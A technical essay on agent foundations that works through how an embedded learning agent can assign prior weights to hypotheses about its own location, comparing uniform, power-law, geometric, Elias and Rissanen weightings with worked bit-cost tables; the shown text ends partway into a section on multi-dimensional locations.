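# How embedded learning agents should weight hypotheses about their own location in a world

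## What must an embedded agent assume about where it is?

An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. The processes that drive the rest of that world also carry out the agent's computations, and its sensors pick up only what happens at one place, from one moment onward. Robots, people, and learning programs inside larger simulations are all embedded agents. To forecast its next observation, such an agent needs a model of how the world unfolds and an assumption about where in that world its observations come from. It will seldom know this location for certain, so it needs a probability for each possible place before any evidence arrives.

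How to choose these assumptions is a question in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and action. The tools for answering it, most of which are older than the question, come from information theory, Bayesian prediction, and anthropic reasoning, which studies what observers can infer from their own position.

### A map without a position

Suppose a world's whole history is the ten-bit string 0001011100, and an agent knows this string perfectly. Its sensor reads the string from left to right, one bit at a time, but the agent does not know at which bit the sensor starts. Each of the eight possible three-bit sequences occurs in the string exactly once, with 000 starting at the first bit, 001 at the second, 010 at the third, 101 at the fourth, and so on up to 100 at the eighth. Knowing the string therefore doesn't rule out any sequence for the agent's first three observations.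 If the agent gives the eight starting points equal probability, each sequence gets probability 1/8, the same as it would get from someone who had never seen the string and expected fair coin tosses. If the agent also knows that the sensor starts at the fourth bit, it can predict 1, 0, 1 and every later bit with certainty.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the same complaint about theories in physics. A theory can describe an enormous universe without error and still be useless for prediction if it doesn't specify where the observer is. Hutter treats an observer's experience as a single binary sequence that grows with time. He splits a complete theory into two programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts the observer's sequence from it. The second program has to specify the observer's position, which way the observer's camera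 points, and what the camera can resolve.

A simpler version is enough for most of what follows. A world model q is a program or probability distribution that generates the whole history of a candidate world. A location n is the place in that history where the agent's observations start. A joint hypothesis is a pair (q, n). The pair makes predictions, which in general neither q nor n can do alone.

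Treating n as a positive integer is less restrictive than it may seem. Hutter points out that one can number all the points of space and time that have rational coordinates. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents an embedded agent as an automaton that occupies a finite part of a larger computation. Its example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells under one simple local rule. A location there is a finite set of cells, and one can number finite sets of cells too. The choice of numbering still matters, because it can decide which places get small numbers.

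### Bayes' rule for pairs

Let w(q) be the prior weight of world model q, and let π(n|q) be the location weight, the prior probability of location n if q is the true world. Where the location weights are the same in every world, π(n) will do. After observations o, Bayes' rule gives

posterior of (q, n) ∝ w(q) · π(n|q) · P(o | q, n),

where the last factor is the probability of the observations for an agent at n in world q. In a deterministic world that factor is 1 if the string from n onward matches the observations and 0 if it does not.

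As a small example of how the parts interact, suppose the world is the twelve-bit string 011010011011, and the agent considers three locations, 2, 5 and 8, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (The weights sum to 7/8, but the agent can always rescale them.) The agent then observes 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Location | Bits read from there | Weight at the start | After 1 | After 11 | After 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
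| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The first observation, a 1, fits all three locations, so it leaves their relative weights unchanged. The second, also a 1, rules out location 5. Locations 2 and 8 agree on the third and fourth observations, so the odds between them stay at the prior's 4 to 1. The fifth bit is 0 at location 2 and 1 at location 8, so the agent forecasts a 0 with probability 4/5. This forecast comes entirely from the location weights. If the weights of 2 and 8 were swapped, the same agent with the same map and data would forecast a 0 with probability 1/5.

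Location weights also affect which world the agent comes to favor. Suppose it gives prior weight 1/2 to a world in which every bit is a fair coin toss, and only 1/16 to the twelve-bit string. The coin world needs no location, since every place in it yields the same forecast. After five observations, the coin hypothesis has weight 1/2 · 1/32 = 1/64. If the agent is at location 2 of the string, the pair (string, 2) still has weight 1/16 · 1/2 = 1/32 and leads by two to one. If it is at location 8, the pair (string, 8) has weight 1/16 · 1/8 = 1/128, and the coin hypothesis leads by two to one. The string is the true world in both cases, but from location 8 it ends before the agent has seen enough bits to overcome that location's low prior weight.

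### From probabilities to bits

Probabilistic forecasts are usually scored by log loss, which is log2(1/p) bits when the agent gave probability p to what happened. The loss is one bit if p was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and zero if the agent was certain. In the twelve-bit example, an agent at location 2 loses 0.49 bits on the second observation and 0.32 on the fifth, for a total of 0.81. An agent at location 5 loses 1.81 bits, all on the second observation, and an agent at location 8 loses 2.81 in total. Each total is log2(1/π(n)), which is 1, 2 or 3 bits for these locations, minus the 0.19 bits that come from rescaling weights that sum to 7/8.

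The general fact takes one line. The probability the agent gives to its whole observation sequence is a sum over all joint hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any single term w(q) · π(n|q) · P(o | q, n). Taking logarithms,

total log loss ≤ log2 1/w(q) + log2 1/π(n|q) + log2 1/P(o | q, n).

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what makes agents inside their environments hard to formalize, gives a loss bound for any Bayesian learner with a prior over competing "experts". If each expert is a pair of a world q and a place n in it, the agent loses at most log2 1/w(q) + log2 1/π(n|q) bits more than a rival who knew the right pair from the start, however long the agent lives. Using pairs only splits the bound into one term for the world and one for the place.

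Those penalties are also code lengths. A prefix code assigns binary codewords to objects so that no codeword begins another, which lets a reader tell where each one ends. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives 0, 10 and 11 as an example of a prefix code, and 0, 10 and 01 as a counterexample, because 0 begins 01. For the three locations above, the codewords 0, 10 and 110 would work, with lengths 1, 2 and 3.

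The Kraft inequality states that the codeword lengths L of any prefix code satisfy

Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1,

and that, conversely, any list of whole-number lengths with this property belongs to some prefix code. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove the inequality with a picture. Each codeword marks off the part of the interval from 0 to 1 whose binary expansions begin with it, a piece of length 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the pieces do not overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1.

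Code lengths and probabilities are therefore interchangeable. A code length of L corresponds to a weight of 2^(−L), and a weight π(n) corresponds to a code length of log2 1/π(n), up to rounding. In the example, the weights sum to 7/8 because the word 111 is unused and could still name a fourth location. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same condition in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* to define what counts as a complexity measure for predictors. The condition implies that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k bits or less, which they call scarcity.

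The same counting argument applies to locations. At most 2^19, or 524,288, locations can have code lengths of 19 bits or less, so under any weighting, nearly half of the first million locations must have code lengths above 19 bits. An agent also can't weight all locations equally when there are infinitely many. If every location n had the same positive weight c, the total weight of any more than 1/c of them would exceed 1. The weights must therefore shrink toward zero, but how fast they shrink and which locations they favor remain open choices.

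Measured in bits, the best joint hypothesis under Bayes' rule is the one with the smallest sum of three terms: the code length of the world model, the code length of the location, and the log loss of the pair on the data. Hutter arrives at the same sum for probabilistic theories, with the observer program in place of n, and roughly estimates the second term. If all the stars that have ever existed are sorted by creation date, it takes about 75 bits to identify the Sun. It takes 3 more to identify the Earth among eight planets and 33 more to identify one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, which corresponds to a prior probability of about 4 × 10^−34. Hutter calls such penalties tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories. This seems right for an observer with a lifetime of sensory data, but it is much less clear for a learner with a few hundred bits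 of experience.

Choosing the shortest pair is riskier than averaging over all of them. After seeing 1101 in the twelve-bit world, an agent that uses the shortest surviving pair concludes that it is at location 2 and predicts a 0 with certainty. If it is actually at location 8, the next bit is 1 and its log loss is infinite, while an agent that averages loses 2.3 bits. Hutter grants the general point and mentions keeping every consistent theory and weighting each by its length as a remedy.

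There is some disagreement about what a location weight means. Hutter's justification for preferring simple theories assumes that the observer's universe and its location in it are random draws, so the prior describes how observers come to be where they are. The minimum description length tutorial makes a weaker claim about codes in general. It says that using a code does not assert that the data come from the corresponding distribution, which may not even exist. On that reading, π(8) = 1/8 commits the agent to losing no more than three bits if location 8 is the right one, without implying that locations are assigned at random. The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but they can lead to different views on what would make one weighting better than another.

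### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

Kolmogorov complexity uses computation to pick one of the many possible codes. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a machine that can run any program. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives the standard example of a simple string, a run of one million ones, which a short phrase describes completely. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Using a different universal machine changes K by at most an additive constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm computes K exactly, so in practice one has to approximate it. For locations, K(n) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs n, where "self-delimiting" means that no valid program is the beginning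 of another. These programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the numbers 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1, which makes them one candidate among several for location weights.

Solomonoff's prior applies the same idea to whole observation sequences. If a universal machine is fed an endless series of fair coin flips as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. A program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the minimal programs whose output begins with x, and short programs dominate the sum. Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture of every computable probability distribution over sequences, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The predicted probability of the next bit is M of the sequence with that bit added, divided by M of the sequence so far. If a computable distribution generates the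 sequence, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a version in which the total expected error, over an infinite future, stays below the negative logarithm of the true distribution's prior weight, which is the same kind of penalty as before but for a hypothesis about the observations as a whole.

### Why AIXI has no location

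AIXI, the standard mathematical model of a universal agent, combines Solomonoff's prior with decision theory. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the agent and environment are separate machines, each with its own work tape that the other cannot read. One shared tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back. The exchange runs in cycles, and both work tapes are empty when the first cycle begins. AIXI gives each environment program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. It keeps the programs that would have produced the observations and rewards it received in response to its past actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

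A hypothesis for AIXI is therefore a program that prints AIXI's percepts in order, starting with the first. The agent's first step is step 1 by definition, so the hypothesis doesn't need a variable n.

Specifying a location still adds to the length of a program, however. Suppose, leaving actions aside for simplicity, that the percepts are a stretch of some vast world, starting at position n. A program can reproduce them by generating the world, skipping to n and printing from there. Its length is that of the world program plus a description of n plus a constant for joining the two. The weight of the location is therefore included in the program's length, and the choice of universal machine determines it without anyone stating a prior over places. The same *Technical Introduction* answers the objection that nobody observes the whole history of the universe by saying that the hypothesis must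 then contain a description of the universe and of the observer's location in time and space. Whether an agent should rely on this implicit weighting instead of an explicit prior on location is a separate question.

### The problem from the inside

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) starts from Solomonoff's set-up, in which an agent predicts the next bit from an environment that does not contain it and is scored by log loss. He then asks what the corresponding problem is for an agent computed by its environment, which he calls naturalized induction. He lists three open questions. The first is which environments to include in the test, since almost no programs contain the agent and nobody has satisfactorily defined what containing it would mean. The second is how to score an agent when the environment can access its internals. The third is what prior to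 put on "possible realities". A prior over pairs (q, n) partly answers the third question, but it assumes that n points to something that could be the agent.

Soares also shows why a scaled-down Solomonoff predictor does not solve the problem. Such a predictor considers only programs below some length that take at most t steps per observation. Running them all takes more than t steps per observation, so any world that computes the predictor also needs more than t steps. The predictor's hypothesis class therefore excludes every world that could contain it, and it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

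Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it only through the screen and acting on it only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and it may contain other copies of her, in which case "her" observations no longer arrive through one well-defined channel. AIXI is like Alexei, since it models the environment as having a slot into which the agent fits. Demski and Garrabrant also mention an alternative in which the agent separately represents what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. A location is about the simplest possible bridging hypothesis, since it is a single number. Demski and Garrabrant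 are not convinced that this structure is right, and remark that it is certainly not how anyone imagines babies learning.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to make the commonly alleged failures precise. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the interleaved sequence of actions and percepts, so the same laws must explain both the agent's actions and its percepts. Even in an environment that just repeats each action back as the next percept, there is a sequence of actions on which the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept fails to converge to 1. An adversary has to choose that sequence, and it is uncomputable, so the agent might never produce it. If one rescales the prior so that its probabilities sum to 1 at every step, the agent learns every deterministic environment of the relevant class, whatever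 the actions.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take self-prediction further. Their hypotheses are "universes" that describe agent and environment jointly, and they use a special kind of oracle to obtain agents whose hypothesis class includes worlds containing agents like themselves. They acknowledge that they leave out parts of Demski and Garrabrant's problem, such as an environment that modifies the agent's policy. Location is also missing, because in both theories the data are a history of actions and percepts that begins with the agent's own first action, as in AIXI. An agent that reasons with a model of a world that existed before it and extends beyond it has to put n back in and give it a weight.

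## Which weightings are there, and how fast do they fall off?

The simplest weighting is uniform. If an agent knows that its world has N places, it can give each one the weight 1/N, so specifying any place takes log2 N bits. That is 19.9 bits for a million places and 74.7 bits for 3 × 10^22 places, roughly the number of stars among which Hutter needed 75 bits to pick out the Sun. No weighting has a lower worst case over N places, because raising the weight of one place lowers the weight of at least one other, which then takes more bits to specify.

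### Why equal weights fail in an infinite world

Assigning equal weights requires knowing the number of places, N. Infinitely many places can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would exceed 1. They can't all have zero weight either, because the total would be 0 instead of 1. This second point relies on countable additivity, a standard assumption in probability theory. It means that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive cases is true is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is endless.

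The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti objected to the axiom of countable additivity because it forced him to choose some finite set of integers and give it at least 99% of the probability, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts. He proposed requiring additivity only for finite lists, an approach that *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) takes up. Every integer can then have probability zero while the set of all integers has probability one.

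A weighting that gives every location probability zero is mathematically consistent but of little use to a Bayesian learner. The penalty for location n is log2 1/π(n), which is infinite when π(n) = 0, so the loss bound guarantees nothing at any location. If the agent's observations rule out every location except 5 and 12, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, and the agent needs another rule to decide what to believe.

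Another option is to weight the first N places equally and let N grow, but the result depends on the order in which the places are listed. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the share of even-numbered places approaches one half. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, which still includes every positive integer exactly once, that share approaches one third.

Cosmologists have the same difficulty with eternal inflation, a theory in which space expands forever and produces infinitely many regions like ours. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum, 2012) describes a toy model in which a machine creates three observers every hour forever, one with a blue card and two with red cards. If we group the observers by the hour they were created, one in three has a blue card. The machine then moves the observers into shared rooms, each with one blue-card holder and one red-card holder, which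 suggests that one in two has a blue card. Olum proves that no rule for assigning probabilities can both stay fixed when an observer learns nothing new and give consistent answers to indistinguishable observers who meet. An agent with fixed location weights meets the first condition, so it must sometimes violate the second.

### Weights of 1/n

If the weights have to shrink, it is natural to try giving place n a weight of 1/n. Places 1,000 to 2,000 then get about the same total weight as places one million to two million, so the weighting favors no particular scale. In *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, Eastmond applies this "vague prior" to a person's position in the sequence of human births, but grants that it is more a template for a distribution than an actual distribution.

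We can divide the positive integers into blocks, where block k contains the 2^k integers from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1. Each integer in block k has a weight of more than 1/2^(k+1), so the block's total weight is more than 1/2. There are infinitely many blocks, so the weights have an infinite sum and no constant can rescale it to 1.

Weights proportional to 1/n work well if the agent knows that there are at most N locations. The sum of 1/n up to N is about ln N + 0.58, so specifying location n takes log2 n + log2(ln N + 0.58) bits. For N = 3 × 10^22, the second term is only 5.7 bits. Specifying a location therefore takes at most 5.7 bits more than it would with equal weights, and dozens fewer if n is small.

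### Geometric weights and power laws

Geometric weights shrink by a fixed factor r at every step:

π(n) = (1 − r) · r^(n−1), with r between 0 and 1.

Geometric weights, which give location n the weight (1 − r)rⁿ⁻¹, sum to 1, and the number of bits needed to specify a location grows linearly with n. With r = 1/2, location n takes exactly n bits, so the millionth location takes a million. If the agent knows the scale in advance, it can set r so that the average location is one million, and the millionth location then takes only 21.4 bits. A location a hundred times farther out takes 164 bits, and beyond that the number soon becomes impractically large again.

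Power-law weights shrink by a fixed factor at every doubling:

π(n) = n^(−α) / ζ(α), where ζ(α) = 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …

The blocks show when this sum is finite. Block k contributes at most 2^k · 2^(−kα) = 2^(−k(α−1)), and these bounds form a convergent geometric series when α is greater than 1. At α = 1 the weights are 1/n and the sum diverges. The cost is

log2 1/π(n) = α log2 n + log2 ζ(α).

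For α = 2, ζ(2) is about 1.645, so specifying location n takes 2 log2 n + 0.72 bits, or 40.6 bits for n = 10^6.

An exponent closer to 1 reduces the number of bits needed for distant locations but raises the constant, since ζ(α) grows roughly like 1/(α − 1). The constant, which applies even at location 1, is 3.4 bits at α = 1.1 and 6.7 bits at α = 1.01. With this approximation for ζ, the exponent that minimizes the total number of bits for a given n is about 1 + 1/ln n, and the total is then about log2 n + log2 log2 n + 0.9. For n = 10^6, the exponent is 1.07 and the total is 25.2 bits.

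An agent can't choose its exponent by looking up its location, but it can average over exponents. Suppose it spreads its belief evenly over all α between 1 and 2. Writing s for α − 1 and replacing 1/ζ(α) by s, the averaged weight of a large n is roughly

∫ s · n^(−1−s) ds ≈ 1 / (n · (ln n)²), with s running from 0 to 1.

The replacement changes the answer by at most a factor of 2. The average falls off more slowly than any power law with α above 1, because any fixed positive power of n eventually exceeds the square of log n. The information theorist Peter Elias reached practically the same weighting decades ago while looking for good codes.

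### Elias's three codes

*Universal codeword sets and representations of the integers* (Elias, 1975) presents codes designed to perform well when the distribution of the integers is unknown. Writing n in binary takes k + 1 digits, where k is log2 n rounded down. For example, 37 is 100101 in binary, which has six digits. The digits alone aren't a prefix code, because the reader can't tell where they stop, so the code must also encode how many there are. Elias's gamma, delta and omega codes do this in increasingly elaborate ways.

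**Gamma.** Write k zeros and then the digits. For 37, k is 5, so the codeword is 00000 100101 (the space is only for legibility). A reader who counts five zeros knows that six digits follow. The length is 2k + 1, here 11 bits, and the weight is 2^(−2k−1). Since n lies between 2^k and 2^(k+1),

1/(2n²) ≤ π(n) < 2/n².

The gamma weights are therefore a power law with α = 2, except that they fall in steps. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the smooth version, with a code length of 2 log2 n + 1 bits, as its standard code for integers. Those weights sum to only 0.82, which leaves about 0.18 of the probability unused.

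The **delta** code writes the number of binary digits in gamma, then the digits themselves without the leading 1, which is always there. Six in gamma is 00110, so 37 becomes 00110 00101, which is 10 bits. *The Construction of Near-Optimal Universal Coding of Integers* (Yan and Han, 2025) derives the general length, 1 + k + 2⌊log2(k + 1)⌋, where k is the number of digits after the leading 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. Up to a constant factor, the weight is 1/(n · (log2 n)²), the same shape as the average over power laws.

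The **omega** code puts the number of digits before the number, then the length of that length before it, and so on until the length is trivial. *On Universal Codes for Integers* (Allison, Konagurthu and Schmidt, 2019) describes a variant with the same codeword lengths that is easy to do by hand. For example, 100101 has six digits. One less than six is 5, or 101 in binary, which has three digits. One less than three is 2, or 10, which has two digits, and one less than two is 1. The variant writes these pieces in reverse order and changes the leading 1 of every piece except the last to a 0, which marks the piece as a length. The result is 0 00 001 100101, or 12 bits.

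Omega is longer than delta here, and its advantage appears at much larger numbers. Both codes use 349 bits for 10^100, but for 10^10,000 omega uses 33,243 bits and delta uses 33,250.

All three codes give equal weight to the integers within a block and differ only in how they divide weight among blocks. Block k has 2^k members, so its total weight is 2^k times the weight of one member. Gamma gives block k a total of 2^(−k−1). Delta gives it the gamma weight of the integer k + 1. Omega gives it half the omega weight of the integer k, for every k from 1 up. These totals make the tail masses easy to calculate.

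### Rissanen's universal prior

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, proposed a prior whose cost has no steps for rounding to whole bits:

log2 n + log2 log2 n + log2 log2 log2 n + … + log2 2.865,

where the sum includes only the positive terms. For n = 10^6 the terms are 19.93, 4.32, 2.11, 1.08 and 0.11, and the constant adds 1.52, for a total of 29.1 bits. Allison and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation to the omega code. Rissanen says that his way of interpreting the prior makes sense even for an individual object. That suits an agent with one location, which nobody may ever have drawn at random.

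The constant 2.865, which *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) gives as 2.865064, is the sum of the weights before rescaling. Comparing the sum with the integral of 1/(x · log2 x · log2 log2 x · …), again keeping only the factors greater than 1, shows why it is finite. Between 1 and 2 the integrand is 1/x, and the integral is ln 2, about 0.69. Substituting u = log2 x turns the stretch from 2 to 4 into the stretch from 1 to 2 and multiplies the integral by ln 2. The same substitution turns 4 to 16 into 2 to 4, 16 to 65,536 into 4 to 16, and so on, so each piece is ln 2 times the one before. The pieces are 0.69, 0.48, 0.33, … and add up to 2.26. The sum over integers is somewhat larger, but it converges for the same reason. With natural logarithms in place of base 2, every piece would equal 1 and the total would be infinite, so this weighting falls off almost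 as slowly as it can while keeping a finite sum.

### What each location costs

The table gives code lengths in bits. Allison and colleagues list the omega lengths for 1, 100 and 10^6, and the other entries follow from the formulas.

| Weighting | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10^6 | n = 3 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, N = 3 × 10^22 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 1/n, cut off at 3 × 10^22 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 25.6 | 80.4 |
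| Geometric, r = 1/2 | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Geometric, average 10^6 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 40.6 | 150.1 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 25.3 | 85.5 |
| Elias gamma | 1 | 13 | 39 | 149 |
| Elias delta | 1 | 11 | 28 | 87 |
| Elias omega | 1 | 13 | 31 | 88 |
| Rissanen | 1.5 | 12.9 | 29.1 | 86.9 |

The choice among delta, omega and Rissanen's prior hardly matters at these sizes. Switching from any of them to an inverse-square law adds about 10 bits at the millionth location and more than 60 at the most distant one. The power law with α = 1.1 looks like the best choice among the weightings without a cutoff, but only because the table omits more distant locations. At location 10^100 it requires 368.8 bits, about 20 more than delta.

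### Elias's universality theorem

Suppose a location is drawn from some distribution p, and the agent knows only that p(n) never increases with n. Even if it knew p, encoding the location would take at least H = Σ p(n) log2 1/p(n) bits on average, the entropy of p. Elias called a code universal if its average length is at most a constant times the larger of H and 1, with the same constant for every such p with finite entropy.

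The proof rests on one observation. Because p never increases, each of the first n locations has at least the probability p(n), and together they have at most 1. Hence n · p(n) ≤ 1, or

p(n) ≤ 1/n, and therefore log2 n ≤ log2 1/p(n).

Averaging over p gives Σ p(n) log2 n ≤ H. The gamma code has length at most 1 + 2 log2 n, so its average length is at most 1 + 2H. This is at most three times the larger of H and 1. The same steps work for any code whose length is at most R1 + R2 log2 n for some constants R1 and R2.

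Delta's average code length is at most 1 + H + 2 log2(1 + H). The last term follows because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. When H is 100 bits, the bound is about 114 bits for delta and 201 for gamma. The ratio of delta's average length to the entropy approaches 1 as the entropy grows, a property Elias called asymptotic optimality. Yan and Lin (2021) note in *A Tighter Upper Bound of the Expansion Factor for Universal Coding* that omega also has this property but gamma does not.

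The bound p(n) ≤ 1/n is also useful to an agent that doubts its location was drawn by any random process. It implies that every never-increasing weighting assigns at least log2 n bits to location n. At n = 10^6, delta assigns 28 bits and the minimum is 19.9, so no never-increasing weighting can improve on delta by more than 8.1 bits, whatever information was used to choose it. At n = 3 × 10^22, the largest possible improvement is 12.3 bits.

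Yan, Han and Yang prove a converse in *On Some Properties for Universal Coding of Integers and Its Generalization*. A code whose codeword lengths never decrease with n is universal only if the length for n is at most R1 + R2 log2 n, for some constants R1 and R2. In terms of weights, a weighting that never increases with n is universal exactly when it dominates some power law. This includes every power law with α above 1 and excludes all geometric weightings.

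Information theorists have worked hard on the constant. Yan and Han report a best possible factor of exactly 3 for gamma, between 2.5 and 2.75 for delta, and between 2.1 and 3 for omega. Their own code achieves 2.0386, and they reprove that no code can get below 2. Their proof uses a distribution that puts probability 1 − 1/m on location 1 and spreads the remaining 1/m evenly over the next 2^m locations. For large m, its entropy is close to 1 bit. A code that uses one bit for location 1 needs about m + 1 bits for each of the others, so its average is about 2 bits. Half of that comes from using a whole bit for location 1, even though it is nearly certain. The exact constant matters less to an agent than to someone designing a file format, because an agent's weights needn't be powers of 1/2.

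Elias's theorem applies to agents that have numbered the more probable locations first. If p instead puts all its probability on location 10^6, its entropy is zero, but gamma still uses 39 bits to encode that location.

### How much weight remains far away

The tail mass beyond a location is the prior probability the agent gives to being farther out. For a power law, comparing the sum with an integral gives a tail beyond n of about n^(1−α) / ((α − 1) ζ(α)), which is 0.61/n when α = 2. For gamma, the blocks from 2^k onward have total weights 2^(−k−1), 2^(−k−2), …, so the weight at and beyond 2^k is exactly 2^(−k).

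Delta gives block k the weight that gamma gives k + 1, so delta's tail from 2^k onward equals gamma's tail from k + 1 onward. For example, delta's tail from 2^1023 onward equals gamma's tail from 1,024 onward, which is 1/1,024. Omega's tail from 2^k onward is half its tail from k onward. It is therefore 1/2 from 2 onward, 1/4 from 4, 1/8 from 16, 1/16 from 65,536 and 1/32 from 2^65,536.

| Weighting | At and beyond 2^20 (10^6) | At and beyond 2^75 (4 × 10^22) | At and beyond 2^1023 (9 × 10^307) |
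|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2 | 6 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−23 | 7 × 10^−309 |
| Elias gamma | 1 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−23 | 1 × 10^−308 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 2 × 10^−31 |
| Elias delta | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Elias omega | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Rissanen | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Weightings with nearly equal code lengths can have very different tails. Delta and Rissanen's prior differ by only 0.1 bits at location 3 × 10^22, but Rissanen's prior puts eleven times as much total weight on the locations beyond about that point, because small differences in code length add up over a very large number of locations.

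As de Finetti complained, every weighting concentrates 99% of its weight on some finite set, but the agent can make that set larger or smaller by choosing a different weighting. The set is the first 110 locations for gamma and the first 7 × 10^32 for delta. For omega, even the first 2^(2^65,536) locations hold less than 99% of the weight.

Allison and colleagues say that the distribution implied by a universal code must have infinite entropy. This is true of delta and omega, but not of gamma. If the location is drawn from gamma's weights, the average code length is Σ 2^(−k−1) · (2k + 1) = 3 bits.

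### No weighting falls off most slowly

The minimum description length tutorial describes Rissanen's code as having lengths that grow as slowly as possible. Taken literally, that can't be right, because any weighting can be beaten. Let T(n) be the total weight at and beyond n under some weighting π that never reaches zero, and define new weights

π′(n) = √T(n) − √T(n+1).

The new weights π′(n) = √T(n) − √T(n+1) sum to √T(1), which is at most 1. Since π(n) = T(n) − T(n+1), the ratio π′(n)/π(n) equals 1/(√T(n) + √T(n+1)), which grows without limit as the tail T(n) shrinks. If π(n) follows an inverse-square law, its tail is proportional to 1/n and the new weights are proportional to n^(−3/2).

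Filmus (2013), in *Universal Codes of the Natural Numbers*, proves a stronger version for codes. Given any sequence of codes whose codewords never get shorter as the numbers grow, an algorithm can construct another such code that eventually beats each of them by any chosen number of bits. Allison and colleagues give an example, a modified omega code that also compresses the count of its own sections. It first beats omega at a tower of eight 2s, each the exponent of the one below. Improvements at numbers that large make no practical difference, but they rule out choosing a weighting for having the slowest falloff.

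### Complexity weights

Complexity weights, 2^(−K(n)), come closest to being an exception, because they don't depend on size alone. The number 2^1000 has a short program and so a large weight, while most numbers near it have no description much shorter than their thousand binary digits. Whether an agent should favor locations with short descriptions is a separate question.

A fixed program can decode the delta code, so K(n) is at most the delta length of n plus a constant. The same argument works for any computable weighting π, with a program that decodes the corresponding code:

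K(n) ≤ log2 1/π(n) + c, so 2^(−K(n)) ≥ 2^(−c) · π(n).

The constant c depends on π but not on n, so complexity weights dominate every computable weighting. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the theorem for a larger class, the lower semicomputable weightings, which an algorithm can approximate from below but may not be able to bound the remaining error. Complexity weights belong to this class. The square-root recipe still produces weights that fall off more slowly, but those weights lie outside it.

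No computable weighting dominates the complexity weights in return. Given a computable π, consider the first location whose weight is below 2^(−1000). The number 1,000 and the program for π are enough to find it, and 1,000 takes 16 bits in delta code. The location's complexity is therefore at most 16 bits plus a constant, even though π gives it a weight below 2^(−1000). Replacing 1,000 with larger numbers makes the gap arbitrarily wide. However, *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that some computable weightings, including never-increasing ones, come within a constant factor of the complexity weights at infinitely many locations.

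The tail of the complexity weights shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) notes that this tail is, up to a constant factor, at least as heavy as the tail of any computable weighting. If f is a computable function that starts from at most 1 and decreases to zero, however slowly, then the weights √f(n) − √f(n+1) are computable and have the tail √f(n). The tail of the complexity weights is therefore at least some positive constant times √f(n), so its ratio to f(n) grows without limit.

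According to a result in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011), some computable weightings have a tail that falls below 2^(−k) only at a location greater than the running time of every halting program of about k bits. No algorithm can compute a bound on these running times for all k, so the tail shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. The complexity weights have a tail at least as heavy, so theirs also shrinks this slowly. With one of these computable weightings, an agent can compute each weight but can't work out how far it must go to cover 99% of the total.

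### Places in more than one dimension

Real locations are usually points in space or spacetime, and an agent may prefer to weight them by their distance r from some origin. Suppose space consists of unit cells in d dimensions and each cell has a weight proportional to r^(−β). The number of cells between distances R and 2R is proportional to R^d, and each has a weight of about R^(−β), so the total weight of this shell is proportional to R^(d−β). The sum of these totals over successive doublings of R converges only if β is greater than d.

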